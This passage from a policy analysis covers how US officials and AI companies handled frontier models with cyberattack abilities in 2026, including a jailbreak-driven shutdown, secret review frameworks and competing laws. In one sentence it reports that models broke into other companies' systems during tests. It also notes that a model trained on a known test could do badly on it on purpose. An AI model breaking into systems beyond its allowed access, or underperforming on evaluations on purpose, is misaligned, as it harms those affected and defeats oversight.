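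In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar proposal earlier that month, in an essay that also called for protection against political favouritism. Such a law would bind Anthropic's competitors too, so the company had a commercial reason to prefer it to a letter aimed at Anthropic alone. The proposal is still sound. Its main weakness is that a full hearing could take weeks while a real jailbreak spread. A law could deal with this by allowing a brief emergency suspension and requiring officials to show the company their evidence soon afterwards.

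### The practitioners' letter

Two days after the directive, security practitioners published an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported 54 signers on 15 June, and *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reported more than 100 later that day. The signers included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook; Joe Levy, the chief executive of the security company Sophos; Sandra McLeod, who is responsible for security at Zoom; and people who worked at Adobe and Nvidia.

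The signers wanted the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks in future through an "open, scientific and transparent process". They conceded that Mythos was "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said it was "not uniquely good". Many of them already used other models, including open ones, for security work. They also thought that Chinese models were only months behind and that the directive would therefore take tools from defenders without depriving America's adversaries of much.

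Anthropic's later tests support the signers' claim about uniqueness well if it refers only to what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. If the claim covers everything the underlying model could do, it was probably too strong. Mythos Preview had already stood out from earlier models in British government tests, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5 found and exploited flaws better than any other model. The signers also called the withdrawn models the "best capabilities" for defenders, which is hard to reconcile with the broader reading. They needed only the narrower reading, because the government had acted over a particular jailbreak.

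Many signers had money at stake. Security companies build products on these models and lose sales when a model becomes unavailable. Stamos was chief product officer of Corridor, an AI security company, and Nvidia was a Glasswing partner that sells chips to AI developers. These interests are a reason to discount the signers' warnings about market uncertainty and American leadership, which are hard to test. The interests matter much less for the claim about other models, since anyone with access to those models and Amazon's report could check it.

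The signers did not speak for the whole profession either. Later in June, Stamos told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in the industry saw a factual basis for the government's action (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)). But SC Magazine UK reported that many experts found the restrictions understandable, though hard to apply. William Wright, who runs the security company Closed Door Security and did not sign, told Poireault that the government's reaction suggested its worries were real, but he also thought the sudden ban had caused chaos.

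The government lifted the controls sixteen days after the letter, but there is little sign that the letter was the reason. The Commerce Department gave no immediate reply, and Lutnick credited his staff's evaluation. Anthropic had also changed its safeguards, and members of Congress were asking questions. The letter may have made it easier for officials to lift the controls by showing that respected defenders would support them. The signers did not get the open process they wanted. Practitioners had eventually joined the American delegation in the Wassenaar talks, but this time they were not part of the negotiations between Anthropic and the government.

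### The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, since before the Fable 5 directive. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the initial release to a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that the offices asked because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. The US government had not previously asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

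OpenAI's rules would have allowed a wider release. The company reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model had not reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks for an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself. On another test of attack-writing, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text, so officials had some reason to treat the two models alike.

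On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to roughly 20 customers. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who they were, but AsiaOne reported that the administration had approved them. Approving each customer would give officials a veto over early access. The company complied but argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, defenders and partners abroad.

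Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts and co-author of a bipartisan AI bill, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. OpenAI mostly disliked the delay. Trahan objected to how the decisions were made, so her complaint would apply even if officials had approved every customer within an hour.

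The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had approved the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

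That was correct under the executive order, but OpenAI had received the request less than two weeks after a government letter took its main rival's best models offline. When Kessler was later asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. A company can refuse such a request, but at considerable risk.

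The testing may well have been useful. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials and called their technical abilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). However, these officials could delay OpenAI's next model, which gave him good reason to compliment them.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The Fable 5 dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. When it restored the model, Anthropic said it was drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In a fuller version, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

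| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with other tools | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

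The four scores add up to a provisional level, from 0 for a harmless finding to 4 for a critical one. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in widely used software in 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. Today the same behaviour would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

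This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, and it would have given both sides in June something specific to argue about. It also favours developers. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the jailbreak that led to the shutdown would probably have scored zero. A jailbreak's severity score also falls whenever another company releases a stronger model, even if attackers can still do just as much harm, so a series of careless releases could make each new one look harmless.

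The companies drafting the scale build these models, sell access to them or invest in their developers. Outsiders could give advice but had no part in the drafting. The government gave feedback, and Anthropic invited comments by email from universities, civil society and anyone else. Anthropic also started a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks. It promised to start countermeasures at once against the most severe ones, but did not promise to take a model offline.

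Besides offering a common scale, Anthropic promised government officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work with them, computing power for their tests, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. The government gained much more information from the dispute, while outside practitioners mainly gained an address to send comments to.

### The framework of August

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework the executive order required was ready (Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026)). The next day officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework.

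Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended or heard about the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies will review it. During the review, the officials will keep the model in a secure environment, log who uses it and limit access by the developer's own staff.

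Thirty days roughly matches the minimum in the EU's code of practice. But a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic had also just disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. Officials could hardly expect Chinese developers to volunteer their models, and an American developer of open models may welcome avoiding a review. But some smaller companies feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Only a handful of companies attended officials' discussions of the framework, so most of those smaller competitors had no chance to raise this concern.

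Critics with quite different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies could read would not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Trahan wanted the work done by a civilian agency, where people could see and question it.

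Supporters replied that a voluntary scheme now was better than a compulsory one years away, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. That is a fair defence of making the scheme voluntary, but not of keeping its text secret. Officials have a plausible reason to classify the tests themselves, since a developer that had seen a test could train a model to do badly on it, and foreign governments could learn what worries American agencies. Officials would risk much less by publishing who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can object. In 2017, the White House published that kind of information about its decisions on software flaws.

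### Access as a matter of national security

Louise Marie Hurel gave the most developed criticism of this approach in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written after the June directive for RUSI, a British defence and security institute. She described the events as securitisation, a term from security studies for treating an issue as a threat so urgent that a small circle may take exceptional measures outside ordinary politics. Hurel accepted that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but she objected that a few people were deciding who could use the models, on terms that nobody else could see.

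She expected access to become fragmented, because each company and government would set its own tiers, and people outside the United States to be excluded. She also expected that, without common standards, each developer would have to bargain with the government alone, which would make it easier for officials to shape what the company sells. A developer might also give way willingly, since status as a trusted partner could help it win government contracts.

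The summer's events support her points about bargaining and exclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated separately, on different terms, and each had more reason to please officials than to defend its rival. Foreign customers lost Fable 5 overnight, and their governments had no part in the decision. In August the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warned that Britain had to plan for the withdrawal of American models that protect its essential services. Hurel thought such fears would push countries towards their own models or open Chinese ones, leaving Washington with less control over how people use AI.

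For comparison, Hurel pointed to the EU, where the AI Office can demand access to a model under powers set out in a published law that companies can read. However, European regulators had not yet dealt with a reported jailbreak in a model already in public use, so it is uncertain whether their procedure would be fast enough. Hurel conceded that formal standards take a long time to agree, and suggested starting with published criteria for what triggers a review and what makes an organisation a trusted partner.

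The table sets out the roles that companies, officials and reporters have described. Some people may also have given advice in private.

| Step in 2026 | Who decided | Whom they consulted | Who learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | President Trump | Federal agencies and Anthropic | Most practitioners, foreign governments, the public |
| Launch of Fable 5, 9 June | Anthropic | US government, UK AI Security Institute, private testers | Most practitioners, the public |
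| Export directive, 12 June | Commerce Department, with Treasury and White House officials | Amazon, the NSA and, for a few hours, Anthropic | Congress, practitioners, foreign governments, customers |
| Worldwide shutdown, 12 June | Anthropic, to comply with the directive | Nobody outside, as far as is known | Customers |
| Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | Commerce Department | Anthropic | Organisations not on the list, the public |
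| Limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | White House offices and the Commerce Department | Congress, other customers |
| End of the export controls, 30 June | Commerce Department | Anthropic, Amazon, government testers | Practitioners, the public |
| Draft jailbreak scale, July | Anthropic and its Glasswing partners | US government; anyone could comment on the draft | Practitioners outside Glasswing, the public |
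| General release of GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | OpenAI, after government testing | Commerce Department | The public |
| Voluntary framework, August | White House and federal agencies | A handful of large AI companies | Smaller developers, practitioners and the public, who still could not read it |

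## Competing proposals for shared decisions, September to December 2026

The White House had still not published its framework for reviewing frontier models a month after finishing it. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged President Trump on 9 September to release it. ARI had already criticised the secrecy in August. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were also asking for binding federal rules, but they differed on how much power officials should have.

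### OpenAI restricts Astra

OpenAI was meanwhile making another release decision under its own rules. On 1 September it announced that Astra had become the first model to reach the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks, after coming close in August. Fried (2026) writes in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that Astra combined two previously unknown flaws during tests, and that OpenAI was reporting them to the maintainers.

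OpenAI planned to release Astra to everyone but to keep the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers. It had slowed the release to add safeguards, which it warned might interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. The company also conceded that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and repairing their own weaknesses.

Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI had a written threshold for this kind of danger before the model existed, so critics could hardly accuse it of inventing a reason afterwards. But OpenAI had set the threshold itself, judged that Astra met it, and weighed the harm to defenders against the danger from attackers. A hospital that needed the withheld features could only ask OpenAI to reconsider.

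### A letter from company staff

Employees of AI companies had been pressing for outside involvement since the summer. On 28 July, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors.

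One of 1,100 signers risks much less than an employee who objects alone. The signers also worked where this research was done, so they had better information than most people who sign petitions. However, signing a letter doesn't give anyone a vote. The signers also turned to the government, which suggests they did not expect their employers to slow down on their own.

About seven weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar request. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The title echoes the staff letter, but Amodei's first stated reason was how fast AI had advanced since the summer, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed to his request.

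### Who would test a model and who could stop it

OpenAI had published a detailed plan for a federal law in June, and it pointed Congress back to that plan in the autumn. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the most capable models would have to pass through an evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release:

1. CAISI tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, within a time limit set by law.
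2. It recommends ways to reduce the risk, but it can neither approve nor block the release.
3. The developer decides whether to go ahead.
4. The developer publishes the findings and explains how it responded.

If CAISI missed the time limit because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Yet its plan would leave each release decision to the developer. There is a reasonable case for this, at least at first. CAISI is young, and OpenAI wanted Congress to give it money, specialists and access to classified computers before adding to its duties. An agency with a veto and too few experts might block good models because it could not assess them. Publishing the findings would also put pressure on a developer that ignored them. The review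 board that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 was to rely on the same kind of pressure.

The rule on missed deadlines is harder to defend. It protects companies from endless delay, but it also lets Congress weaken the whole system by underfunding CAISI. Unfamiliar models are the most likely to overrun the deadline, and they also need the most testing.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole field. Anthropic had already asked for compulsory testing and outside evaluators in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). Under the November plan, a developer would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the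 government could block training or releases, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for its own models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that it also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14 days absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of Claude might be enough for AI to improve itself to a far higher level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of the waits Amodei proposed for the law would total 360 to 540 days and give outsiders more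 time to examine each model.

A wait of this kind protects against risky internal uses of advanced models, which a review before public release would miss. The Hugging Face incident was one such case. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that safeguards must also cover these uses. Under OpenAI's plan, outside organisations certified by CAISI would instead periodically assess highly capable models in internal use.

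OpenAI also changed its position during the autumn. It called for governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. By early December its leaders were saying laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. That position is closer to Amodei's plan than to a CAISI that can only make recommendations.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, focused on repairing the existing voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu pointed out that the NSA's director helps set the threshold and decides which models pass it. No outside expert is in a position to catch the director's mistakes. Liu proposed adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.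 Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the government, and Liu wanted the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, to choose the assessors. The centres would therefore be well placed to correct a developer's optimistic tests, but perhaps less willing to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong.

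Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, wrote in September that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Two of the most ambitious drafts would let the government block a model. Senate negotiators wanted to give officials the power to block unsafe models and to place a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others.

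Two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties. The government could stop a model only in an emergency, when the model posed "a serious and immediate danger". Officials did something similar to Fable 5 in June, but under the act Congress would have defined the power beforehand.

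| Proposal | Main duties of developers | Who could stop a model | State laws on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Evaluation before release, yearly audit | Developer | Federal law overrides them |
| Amodei, November | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period | Government or developer | States can mostly go further |
| Federation of American Scientists, October | Voluntary submission, as under the executive order | Developer | No change |
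| Senate draft, September | Duty of care | Government or developer | Federal law overrides them |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Safety framework, incident reports, outside checks | Government in an emergency, or developer | States can go further |

The last column affects who has a voice, because state legislatures have so far passed stronger rules than Congress. OpenAI argued that a single national framework would provide both strong safeguards and certainty for companies. If a company had to satisfy fifty separate reviewers, the most cautious one might also end up deciding for the whole country. But if federal law overrides state laws and the federal agency is weak, nobody else can step in. A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a compromise that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*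 (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### What outsiders could read and whether they could appeal

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that developers should publish more. Under OpenAI's plan, developers would disclose CAISI's findings and publish reports on how they make deployment decisions, with sensitive details removed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for regular public risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. Such reports would help practitioners only if they included enough detail to check, such as what the evaluators tried and how often it worked.

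The Federation of American Scientists made a more modest request that would be easy to grant. Organisations that want early access under the executive order cannot tell what would qualify them as trusted partners, so Liu wanted NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A company that runs water systems could then argue that it met the criteria, and if it were admitted, its competitors could see why. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the classified tests, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse the request.

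The proposals are less clear about who could challenge a decision. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer would have little to appeal because CAISI could not block anything. A practitioner who thought a release was premature could cite the published findings but could not make the developer wait. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promised "due process", which normally means that the government must give its reasons and listen to the company's reply. Their announcement does not mention an appeal for customers, although the June shutdown cut off thousands of defenders who had done nothing wrong.

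Courts offer people another way to have a say, after harm has occurred. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei opposed weakening existing liability law and wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed. Liability gives injured people a say without needing an invitation, and many Americans in Anthropic's survey favoured it. But a patient may find it hard to prove which model a criminal used, and a lawsuit cannot undo a failed operation.

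Before a release, most practitioners would take part as testers or advisers. OpenAI wanted developers to remain free to share models with independent researchers while CAISI worked, so that no single institution controlled all the evidence, though the developer would still choose those researchers. Don Beyer, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, invited experts and "safety leaders" to comment on the outline. This was a good time to ask practitioners, because they had done best in the Wassenaar dispute when they could correct a draft line by line.

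The public would mainly take part by reading the reports and voting for the legislators who write the rules. OpenAI said this fairly directly when it described decisions about risk as a matter for representative government. Elections are a legitimate way to decide how much danger a country accepts, but voters must use the same vote to express their views on taxes, wars and every other issue.

### The charge of regulatory capture

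*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage, often by making life harder for newcomers. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up can. Companies also gain influence by proposing a complete text early. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its annotated edition of OpenAI's plan, observed that the company had offered a full framework while Washington was still searching for one.

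The charge fits some parts of these proposals better than others. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it would seldom affect a small competitor. Anthropic also insists that states may pass stricter laws and that victims may still sue, which a company looking for protection would be unlikely to do. OpenAI's wish to override state laws is easier to explain by self-interest, though a single standard would help smaller developers too. Parekh reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of Amodei's plan, which suggests that investors did not expect it to cost the company much.

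Dave Karpf distrusted Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. His answer was to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

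Sacks and Karpf had good reason to worry about a company writing its own rules. But that worry is a weak argument for having no rules, because without rules the same companies would keep making these decisions themselves.

### The White House Accord

While Congress worked on drafts, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It contains promises on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord covers more than machines that surpass people, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

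The accord is voluntary (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That was a little harsh, since outside audits are more than most companies had promised before. Amodei thought the accord also encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluation.

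The companies' promises were given deadlines in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know the standards. An auditor of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its procedures, not whether a particular model is safe to release. The accord therefore lets outsiders look inside the companies, but the companies still decide whether to release a model.

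### Voices beyond the United States

The accord does not require anyone to consult a foreign government. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a way for other countries to take part. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

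The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes the United States and China, where the leading developers are, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Kenya is not a member, so a bank in Nairobi would be represented only through the African Union, which joined in 2023. Even for members, the compact would probably offer information and consultation at most, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give other countries a veto over its companies' products. Early warning of incidents would still be useful, and Amodei's essay notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting them.

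### An illustration: three outside voices in 30 days

The following example is invented. A developer submits a hosted model that may be able to write working attacks, and officials have 30 days to review it, the longest period the executive order allows. Three groups advise them: professional evaluators, a panel of twelve security practitioners, and a standing mini-public of 24 people who have already spent months learning about AI.

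| Day | Evaluators | Practitioner panel | Standing mini-public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the model, with and without safeguards | Receive a description of its abilities | Hear that a review has begun |
| 2–12 | Run prepared tests and send an interim report | List the software most at risk and estimate repair times | No task yet |
| 13–24 | Try to defeat the safeguards | Question the evaluators and send written advice | Read a plain summary checked by both other groups |
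| 25–26 | Finish the final report | Answer questions | Prepare questions |
| 27–28 | Give evidence | Give evidence | Meet for a weekend and vote |

Officials decide on days 29 and 30 and publish their reasons. The evaluators get 20 business days, the minimum in the EU's code of practice. The panel has to start from interim results, and the mini-public has one weekend.

Even this timetable works only if everyone knows what success rate the evaluators are trying to detect. Suppose they have 50 attack tasks that take two hours each, and want a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success on each task if the model succeeds once in 100 attempts on average. They need 299 attempts per task, because 0.99^299 is just under 5 per cent. All 50 tasks then take about 30,000 hours, or ten days with 125 copies running at once. If officials decide that one success in 1,000 is already dangerous, the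 evaluators need about 3,000 attempts per task, which takes 100 days on the same equipment.

Suppose that the model succeeds in attacking software that hospitals use, and that its safeguards stop most but not all misuse. The panel reports that hospitals take about 60 days to install a patch, and recommends giving their suppliers the model at once. Months earlier, the mini-public had set a limit that rules out general release while a known, unrepaired flaw of this kind threatens emergency care. Over the weekend, its members vote 17 to 7 that releasing the model now would break that limit. Officials could follow both groups by giving the suppliers early access and recommending that the developer delay general release for 60 days. Independent researchers on the panel might object that they would lose access to a useful tool, and officials would have to answer them in the published reasons.

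The three groups could contribute this quickly because other people had already settled the slower questions:

| Question | Why it cannot wait for the review |
|---|---|
| What test result counts as dangerous? | The answer determines how many tests to run, and each side will favour a convenient answer once results arrive |
| How much risk is acceptable? | A citizens' assembly usually needs several months to consider it |
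| Who sits on the panel, and when must a member step aside? | Members may work for companies that gain or lose from the release |
| Who may see secret evidence? | Security vetting can take months |
| Who makes the decision, and who can appeal? | Someone who is losing the argument will dispute the procedure |
| What happens if the review runs late? | Whoever benefits from the default has no reason to hurry |

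OpenAI would let the developer go ahead if the review is late. That is tolerable for a hosted model with strong safeguards, but it would be reckless for a model with open weights, and in that case the developer should wait.
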